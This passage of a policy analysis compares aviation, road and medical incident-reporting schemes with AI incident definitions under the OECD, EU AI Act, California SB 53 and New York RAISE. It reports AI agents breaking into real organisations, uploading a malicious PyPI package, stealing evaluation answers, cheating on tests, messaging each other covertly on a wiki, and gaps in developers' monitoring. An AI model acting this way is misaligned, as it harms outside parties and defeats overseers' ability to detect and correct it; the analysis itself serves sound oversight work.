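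Reports to ASRS are confidential rather than anonymous. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants include their names and contact details so that an analyst can call them with questions. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form that bears the name, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. According to the programme's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, an analyst removes anything else that could identify the reporter but keeps the details that matter for safety.

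In exchange, the reporter gets limited protection. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence in an enforcement case. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot shows the stamped slip, filed the report within 10 days, did not act deliberately and had no other violation on record in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases in which the person was unfit or unqualified to fly. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them.

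The conditions are strict enough that a reckless pilot gains nothing by filing, but a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace by mistake has a good reason to file that week. The FAA then learns about a confusing chart it might otherwise never have heard about. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford comparison of 11 reporting systems, credits this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. It cites NASA's own account of the programme for that claim, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

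ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from these reports, about one for every 280. The alerts go to organisations that can correct the hazard, but NASA cannot make them correct it, and the number of alerts doesn't measure how often they did.

The reports also cannot show how common a hazard is. NASA warns that near-collisions may seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know the programme better. The number of reports about a type of event is a minimum, and the true number of events may be much higher.

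### Mandatory notice and independent investigation

In the US, an aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident that involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. The same rule covers a list of other dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can take custody of wreckage and recordings and question witnesses. Like NASA, it cannot fine anyone or make rules, and it can only recommend changes. People who sue for damages cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence, which separates finding a cause from assigning blame.

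The board also investigates some road accidents, including one of the first deaths involving an AI system. On 18 March 2018 a test car fitted with Uber's own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A basic report would have recorded a pedestrian, a car in automated mode and a safety driver who wasn't watching the road. The NTSB obtained the car's data and found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Engineers could correct both problems in other cars.

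Investigations like this take so much work that a board can handle only a few a year. The Tempe one lasted 20 months. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) cites research finding that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One likely reason is that recommendations save lives only where someone has the money and authority to carry them out.

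The hard part of investigating AI incidents would be getting access to evidence. NTSB investigators can walk around a crash site, but most of the evidence in the Medicare breach was on OpenAI's computers. An AI safety board would need a legal right to see a company's logs and a rule against deleting them.

### The crash order for automated vehicles

The United States already has a mandatory reporting scheme for one kind of AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The first order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA could do this without a new law because it already had the power to demand information about possible defects.

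The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* drives the vehicle itself, as in a robotaxi. A *Level 2* system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must supervise it throughout. A crash counts if either kind of system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* why it needed new crash reports when it already collected some. The older scheme didn't record whether a vehicle had automated driving, collected reports only quarterly, and counted a death only after somebody claimed that a defect had caused it.

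The third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage, monthly.

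The previous version gave companies only one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA dropped that deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly bad crash. A short deadline justifies the burden on companies only if the agency receiving the reports is ready to act on them.

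NHTSA also removed some duplicate reporting. It used to receive separate reports of the same crash from the vehicle's manufacturer, the software developer and the operator, which sometimes caused confusion. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. This rule would suit AI incident reporting, where a developer and a deployer might both know of the same incident.

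Two other cuts may have gone too far. NHTSA no longer requires companies with nothing to report to say so every month. That requirement was tedious for the companies, but it made it easier to tell a month without crashes from a missing report. The agency also stopped asking for Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that regulators need more data about these systems rather than less. NHTSA received 14 comments in 2026, many proposing changes, but in May it decided to keep the order as it was.

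The order now names 106 companies. NHTSA expects 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems and 3,704 of Level 2 systems a year, although it calls the second figure a high estimate. Including updates, it expects companies to file 9,574 reports a year, taking about 19,200 hours and costing about $2.4 million in labour. This excludes the cost of monitoring the vehicles and the agency's own work. Still, $2.4 million is a modest sum for a whole industry, and it is better evidence that mandatory reporting can be cheap than the general arguments in the California report.

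The reports have also contributed to at least one software fix. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars after 22 reports of collisions and apparent traffic violations, based partly on the company's filings under the order. Several of the cars had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo updated the software on about 1,200 cars to avoid such barriers, then formally recalled the earlier version in May 2025.

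### AI in medical devices

Gailmard and colleagues recommend extending existing systems to AI where possible. AI failures in medical devices would be reported to FDA, and those in aircraft to ASRS. This avoids building a new agency and sends reports to people who know the field. But NHTSA already had a reporting system and still had to create another, because the old reports couldn't show whether automation was involved.

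MAUDE has a similar weakness. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in about a quarter of the reports, and that roughly another third contained too little information to tell. An agency with only these reports would struggle to work out how often the AI failed or why.

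Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than Algorithms*, examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. In 82% of them, the problem was the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image, rather than the algorithm. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. A reporting form that covered only AI malfunctions would therefore miss some of the cases most likely to cause harm.

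These studies cover only what somebody noticed and reported. If an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may never discover the error, or may discover it months later and regard it as an ordinary missed diagnosis. A system that works less well for one group of patients may never produce an event that looks like a malfunction. Reports can reveal that an infusion pump's alarm stayed silent, but to find a small drop in an AI system's accuracy, someone has to compare its answers with what later happened to many patients.

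### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The Stanford team reviewed 21 studies of existing reporting systems and concluded that designers of an AI reporting system should consider five things: the events it covers, regular revision of the rules, penalties and legal protection, the mix of mandatory and voluntary reports, and access to the data. They recommend mandatory reporting for a small set of severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief by three of the same researchers, adds that governments can build such a system gradually, without massive new spending or new agencies.

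The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it can't show which features make a system work. All 11 systems give the public some access to their data, for example, so there is no closed system to compare them with. All three researchers also worked on the California report, so its similar recommendations aren't independent support.

The older systems also had advantages that AI lacks, including a stable product. A Baycol tablet was the same in every pharmacy, and its lot number identified the batch. But a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight, and each deployer adds its own instructions, so two people using the same AI product may be using quite different systems. A useful report would have to identify the model version and include the deployer's instructions and the conversation.

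This problem looks solvable, and in one respect AI is easier to study than medicine. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep a complete record of what happened. If it has saved the model, it can also repeat the same request a hundred times to see how often the failure comes back, which doctors can't do with a patient's illness. This advantage disappears when someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

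A second advantage is the drug label, which lists expected reactions and so lets FDA ask for reports of unexpected ones. No AI model has an equivalent, so a body receiving incident reports can't easily tell a new failure from a known one. Developers' published documents on their models' tests and limitations are a start. A regulator could require each developer to keep a public list of known failures and to report quickly any serious failure that isn't on it. The rules would need to stop developers from avoiding reports by listing every conceivable failure in vague terms. The drug rule does this by treating an event as unexpected if it is more severe or specific than the label's description.

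The trained reporters that medicine and aviation rely on are harder to replace in AI reporting. Nurses have a table of reportable events, and pilots know what a near-collision looks like, but someone who follows bad financial advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if people can recognise an event, and they suggest clear criteria and simple forms. These would help a hospital or bank that uses AI every day more than they would help a member of the public who doesn't suspect that anything has gone wrong.

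The most important difference between these fields and AI may be licensing. A drug company that hides reactions can lose the right to sell its drug, and a pilot who breaks a rule can lose the right to fly. Immunity for reporting is valuable to pilots because they face such penalties. General-purpose AI usually needs no licence, so a government that offered developers the same immunity would be offering very little unless it first created a penalty for not reporting. Developers do fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and protection from lawsuits might persuade them to report. But that protection would also limit the ability of people who had been harmed to sue, whereas an injured passenger loses nothing when a pilot is spared an FAA fine.

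The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of how much difference the older deadlines would make. OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by 12 August 2026. Counting from that date, NHTSA's five-day rule would have required a report by 17 August, the 15-day drug rule by 27 August, and the ordinary 30-day device rule by 11 September. OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September would have met only the device deadline, by one day.

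## Which events count as AI incidents

Under most rules written for AI, probably nobody had a duty to report the Medicare breach, although comparing it with older deadlines assumes that somebody did. The breach injured no one, and OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible. A deadline applies only if an event meets the definition that triggers a report, and the main definitions for AI differ on what counts as harm, how much harm is required, and whether unreleased models count.

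### The main definitions

The OECD published the broadest definitions in 2024. They are non-binding and are meant to let countries describe events in the same terms. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, even indirectly, from a malfunction in one or more AI systems or from the way people develop or use them. This includes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A *serious incident* involves a more severe form of one of these harms, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

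Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act closely resembles the OECD's serious incident. It covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" if one of four outcomes results from it, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
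- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is partly circular because the Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission tried to fill this gap for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, with draft guidance that it opened to comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). Misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour can all count as incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

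The Act sets no minimum severity for infringements of fundamental rights, but the draft also limits reporting to significant infringements on a large scale, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. If a recruitment tool unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, the rejection would fit the Act's wording but wouldn't meet the draft's threshold. The limit is practical, since companies would otherwise have to report every proven case of discrimination as a serious incident. But guidance can't change a statute, and a court could still decide that one such rejection is a serious incident.

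Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a different article of the Act, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists categories that follow the Act's four outcomes and specify that harm to health can be mental or physical. The categories also include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the *exfiltration* of model weights (copying them out of the developer's systems). Deaths and disrupted infrastructure count even if the cause is only reasonably suspected.

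California starts from catastrophe instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *critical safety incident* as any of these:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
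- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

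These conditions exclude some very large accidents. Suppose a frontier model recommends the wrong chemical dose to a water company, the staff follow the advice, and 200 people die. The model hasn't helped with a weapon, acted without oversight or escaped control, so on a plain reading the deaths are not a critical safety incident. The OECD and EU definitions would probably cover them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). The legislature originally passed a broader version, in which a "safety incident" included harmless events if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The theft of model weights could qualify, as could a model acting in ways no user had requested. The governor negotiated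 amendments and signed them in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has since adopted California's definition in its SB 315 (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

### Where the definitions differ

| | OECD incident | EU AI Act serious incident | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE critical safety incident |
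|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or possible harm | Actual (possible harm is a hazard) | Actual | Actual, except for serious cybersecurity breaches | Actual, except for some deception by a model |
| Kind of harm | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | As in the Act, plus cybersecurity | Death, injury and very large property damage |
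| Severity | Any | Serious, except for rights | As in the Act | From one injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Causal link | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect | As in the Act, with suspicion enough for deaths and infrastructure | "Results in", "causing" or "materially contribute" |
| Misuse of a working system | Covered | Unclear | Cyberattacks covered, otherwise unclear | Covered for weapons and stolen weights |
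| Slow accumulation | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not for catastrophic risk |
| Use inside the developer | Covered | Doubtful if the model is unreleased | Doubtful if the model is unreleased | Covered |

The EU definition covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", which includes harm that passes through a human decision. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor therefore withholds treatment from a patient who then dies, the death counts as an incident in the EU. In California, a company could more easily argue that the doctor caused the death.

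The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report once it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This standard sets how sure the developer must be and doesn't add any new kinds of event. It lets a developer report before it finishes investigating.

The OECD's definition includes harm from the *use* of an AI system, so it covers criminal misuse of a system that works properly. The EU's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" fits that case badly, but according to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft includes harm from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.

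Some harms accumulate slowly. When pricing algorithms at German petrol stations began reacting to one another, prices rose without any explicit agreement. No single price change was an incident, and no single algorithm was at fault. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, use this example to argue that the Commission's draft is wrongly based on the assumption that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. The OECD's wording avoids both parts of that assumption by including a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". Someone would still have to decide on which day a gradual price rise became reportable. A rule for such harms probably needs a measure that companies check regularly, such as the gap between prices set by algorithms and prices set by people.

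SB 53 covers a model's development and storage as well as its deployment, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. In the EU, the duties of general-purpose model developers begin when a model goes on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This could exclude the experimental model behind the Medicare breach. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required it to. They warn that similar incidents may not be reportable in the future. OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved, and a breach by unreleased models alone would be harder to fit under the Act.

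### Six test cases

The table applies each definition to six events, assuming that the system and the company are ones the rule covers.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies after long conversations with a chatbot | Disputed | Disputed | Probably reportable | Almost certainly not |
| An agent deletes a firm's data | Incident | Disputed | Disputed | No, unless the loss exceeds $1 billion |
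| Thieves copy model weights and nobody is hurt | Hazard, perhaps an incident | Disputed | Reportable | No |
| A model deceives its evaluators in a test | Hazard | No | No | Disputed |
| Driverless cars enter a closed construction zone without injury | Hazard | No | No | No |
| AI voice clones tell voters to stay home | Incident, or a hazard if nobody believed them | Disputed | Disputed | No |

#### The chatbot death

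Suppose a user in despair talks to a chatbot for months, the chatbot repeatedly agrees that the situation is hopeless, and the user takes their own life. Under the OECD and EU definitions, the dispute is about whether the conversations indirectly led to the death. The family may have the transcripts, but the company can point to other causes, such as illness and isolation. In the EU, the company could also argue that the chatbot did not malfunction, because its developer had trained it to be agreeable. That argument is weaker if the guidance treats unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, since few developers would say they expected the chatbot to agree that a user's situation was hopeless.

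The code of practice handles the case better because a developer that reasonably suspects its model contributed to the death can report it without first establishing the cause. In California and New York, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, so it would count only if "loss of control" caused it. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, but a chatbot answering its user in the ordinary way is hard to describe as out of control.

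#### The deleted data

A firm gives a coding agent access to its database, and the agent deletes the database. If the firm restores everything from a backup the same evening, the harm is too small to be serious. If the records are gone for good, whether the incident counts under the EU Act depends partly on whether data is property. The Act doesn't define property, while SB 53 explicitly includes intangible property. Losing personal data might also infringe data protection obligations, but the draft guidance would require a large-scale effect. The code's cybersecurity category doesn't fit well because the firm gave the agent access.

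In California, the loss from the deletion could bankrupt the firm and still fall far short of the $1 billion threshold. Even a larger loss would count only if the deletion resembled a cyberattack or another listed act, or involved the model evading control.

#### The stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere, so the theft is clearly a hazard. It is less clear whether the theft is already an incident under the OECD definition. The theft violates the developer's intellectual property rights, which the OECD counts as harm, but a human thief caused that harm without using the AI system.

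A developer might likewise argue that the theft did not cause "serious harm to property" under the EU Act because the developer still has its own copy. The code avoids this argument by naming exfiltration, though a company could reply that a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's definition.

California and New York require a report of a model's theft only after the theft results in death or injury. That is too late to be much use, because by then the thief may have run the model privately for months, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved in an injury. Arnold and Llerena argue that theft of a model should be reportable even if it has harmed nobody. This seems the easiest of their proposals to accept, because it would produce few reports and a company can tell whether a theft has happened without predicting the consequences.

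#### The deceptive model

SB 53 exempts deception from reporting if it occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exemption, a developer would have to report its own successful safety tests, which would give it a reason to run fewer of them. The exemption doesn't cover a model that unexpectedly cheats on a coding test, for example, but such deception is reportable only if it is directed at the developer and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that fools only an outside evaluator therefore might not count.

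Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to the Hugging Face breach. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete the evaluation with stolen answers. That may be deception, but the public accounts available in July didn't show whether the agents tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company, so the exemption arguably doesn't apply. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

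Their broader objection is that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until somebody has investigated it. A reporting rule should prompt that investigation, but this one can't be applied until the results are in.

#### The voice clones

In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary election. The state opened a criminal investigation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) cites the calls as an example of deepfakes used to try to influence elections.

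The fake voice calls fit the OECD's definition of harm because they interfered with the right to vote, unless every recipient recognised the fake. The voice generator did what its user asked, so the calls would count under the EU Act only if they were treated as foreseeable misuse and infringed obligations under EU law. Similar calls before a national election would be harder to fit within the Act's definition, because the EU's charter of rights guarantees the vote only in European and municipal elections.

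#### The driverless cars

The cars in the construction zone may be the most worrying omission, although their case is not disputed. If they had arrived an hour later, workers might have been there. Only the OECD's hazard category covers the event, and reporting under it is not mandatory. Even the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles would not apply, because there was no crash.

### Narrow or broad triggers

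None of the six events would clearly require a report in California or New York, and legislators partly intended this. To address opponents' concerns, they limited some of SB 53's categories to events that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most of the law's triggers apply only after someone has been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, although he had written a year earlier, when he vetoed a stricter bill, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

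A narrow trigger has several advantages. If the law covers only deaths and injuries, two companies are more likely to classify the same event the same way, so an agency can compare their reports. A small office can read every report. Companies also have less reason to resist the law or to bury an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. These advantages are greatest at the start, when neither the agency nor the companies have experience with reporting.

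The main disadvantage is that very few reports may arrive. Suppose California receives none in a year. Even if developers report every qualifying event, the agency couldn't rule out a true average of three a year, because chance would then produce a year with no events about 5% of the time. An average of three fatal losses of control a year would be alarming. In a scheme that received more reports, a rise from 80 one year to 120 the next would be good evidence of a real increase, provided that companies hadn't changed how they reported.

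The reports that do arrive may add little, since a government would learn of 50 deaths without them. Governments need help finding the smaller failures that the public doesn't hear about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the other 79 resemble it, few or none would count as critical safety incidents.

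A broad trigger would catch more of these cases but could overwhelm the agency. The evaluation group METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. One model, asked to update a web app, instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every attempt required a separate report, the agency would receive thousands of similar reports and could easily overlook an attempt that mattered.

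People disagree about which events count as AI incidents partly because they want reports to do different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals have different, sometimes conflicting, policy goals. An agency that sends emergency teams needs quick reports of severe events only, while one that wants to learn how models fail needs reports of many minor events and can wait for them.

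#### Clear without being narrow

The California report recommends narrow, tightly defined criteria, but a criterion can be narrow without being clear, or clear without being narrow. SB 53's rule on deception is narrow, but lawyers could dispute nearly every word of it. A rule covering any copying of a model's weights without permission would include far more events, because it requires no injury, but it is much clearer. Most of the benefits that Bommasani and colleagues expect from narrow criteria, such as consistent and complete reports, seem to come from clarity.

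This is another reason to list specific events that companies must report whether or not anyone gets hurt. OpenAI proposed something close to one such item in August 2026, when it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Most of this wording describes things an engineer can check. It would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, and probably the break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic said in July its own models had carried out. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, which would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

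A fixed list will miss types of failure that nobody has thought of, so it also needs a general category. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking which information would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. To limit the burden, they would require only light reports for this category and reserve more demanding ones for severe events. This is probably the best compromise, though "unexpected" would need its own definition.

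#### Can the definition change?

The California report's plan to start with narrow criteria works only if somebody can widen them later. Bommasani and colleagues say policymakers could give the agency the authority to do this.

SB 53 mostly leaves out that step. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's provision for an annual review, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can accept equivalent federal rules in place of California's, but it apparently cannot add reportable events itself, so the legislature would have to.

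New York is better placed to revise. Its office can consider additional reporting requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), and from 2028 it can recommend changes to the law in its annual report. It's less certain that the office can add new kinds of events by itself, since the examples in its rulemaking power include further information about incidents that the law already covers.

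Even with such a power, an agency would learn little from mandatory reports about events that its definition excludes. The Hugging Face breach revealed the gap in SB 53 only because two companies chose to disclose the breach. A legislature could therefore have the criteria widen automatically on a set date unless it votes to keep them, so that a lack of reports wouldn't become a reason to do nothing.

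### Near misses

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU Act doesn't mention near misses, but the code of practice does. Developers that sign the code must consider both serious incidents and near misses when they identify a model's risks, and either can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on the model. However, they have to file incident reports only for serious incidents. The AI Office may read about a near miss in an updated model report, but other developers with the same weakness may never hear of it.

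California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer could describe a near miss in these summaries if it involved a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specifically require this.

The best reason to include near misses is that they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, as the United crew's narrow escape near Dulles could have done. Companies may also be more candid about near misses because there is no victim to compensate.

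The main objection to counting near misses as incidents is that AI produces far too many of them. If a user asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent and the chatbot refuses, a safeguard has prevented possible harm. Treating every refusal as a near miss would overwhelm an agency with reports of safeguards working. Pilots can recognise a near-collision by the distance between two aircraft, but no comparable measure exists for how close a model came to causing harm.

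One practical test is what stopped the harm. The developer could include an event in a periodic total if a planned safeguard worked, but would file a separate report if the event got past the safeguards and ended harmlessly because of luck or a last-minute intervention. The failed attempts to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would appear in the total, while the driverless cars would need a separate report because the construction zone was empty only by luck.

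The definition could add the medical device rule's test of whether a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. This would exclude a case where a chatbot narrowly avoids sending an embarrassing email. Outsiders should be able to check these judgements, because the developer has a reason to describe a lucky escape as a safeguard that worked.

A case involving OpenAI in Germany would still be hard to classify. For two months, the company's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to message one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. TNW reports that nobody has shown measurable harm, and Hennis doubts that the event meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI reported it to the Commission anyway.

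The wiki may not have been a near miss, because it isn't obvious what harm the agents nearly caused. A regulator would still want to know that they had found an unplanned way to communicate. For events like this, surprise may be a better trigger for reporting than closeness to harm. A public list of known failures, like the list of side effects on a drug label, would let a regulator check whether an event was unexpected.

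## How incidents are noticed

A legal definition of an incident has no effect until somebody notices an incident. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and for months neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with it. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Another mistook a real company for the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. PBS reported that two of the first three affected organisations told Anthropic they hadn't detected anything.

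Anthropic found these incidents only because other people had found similar ones. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's disclosure led to OpenAI's announcement, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. The search found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had left out some runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

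### What a developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see more of how people use it than anyone else. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes blocking interventions, which stop an action as the model attempts it, from asynchronous monitoring, which reviews the records afterwards. Of the two, only monitoring uncovers incidents, because a blocked action is at most a near miss.

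Developers also look for customers who misuse their models. In a September report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose which cases to present, so they are not a basis for estimating how common misuse is.

Staff cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to address both problems. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description without personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, gives each group a title and discards groups that contain too few people. An analyst might learn that many users want help with tax forms, but would not see anyone's tax form. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, the system recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. The system also exposed a network of accounts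 producing spam for search engines, although each request looked harmless by itself.

Discarding small groups protects privacy but hides rare events. If a chatbot gave three people the same dangerous advice, their conversations would probably form too small a group to be included in the summary. Summaries like these work well for showing that a problem is common. To find a rare and serious incident, a developer needs a monitor designed to detect that kind of incident.

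Monitoring conversations can't show what happened afterwards. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Only OpenAI could produce that figure, but the company doesn't know how many of those users came to harm.

### How reliable is the monitoring?

Monitoring often fails because nobody has applied it to the right records. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million in all.

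OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also found two settings that could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said it fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards.

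After missing the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic later extended its routine after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

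A monitor can also misjudge an incident even when it reads the right record. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but monitors that review a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this as true. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it told the public that its models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of an exercise. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

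In its August risk report, Anthropic said there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

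They also had access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made the monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence alone. A regulator that reads only what a developer publishes could therefore overestimate how well the developer's monitoring works.

The review is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without testing the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its feedback. So the review gives good reason to doubt the monitoring, but it doesn't estimate how many incidents the monitoring misses.

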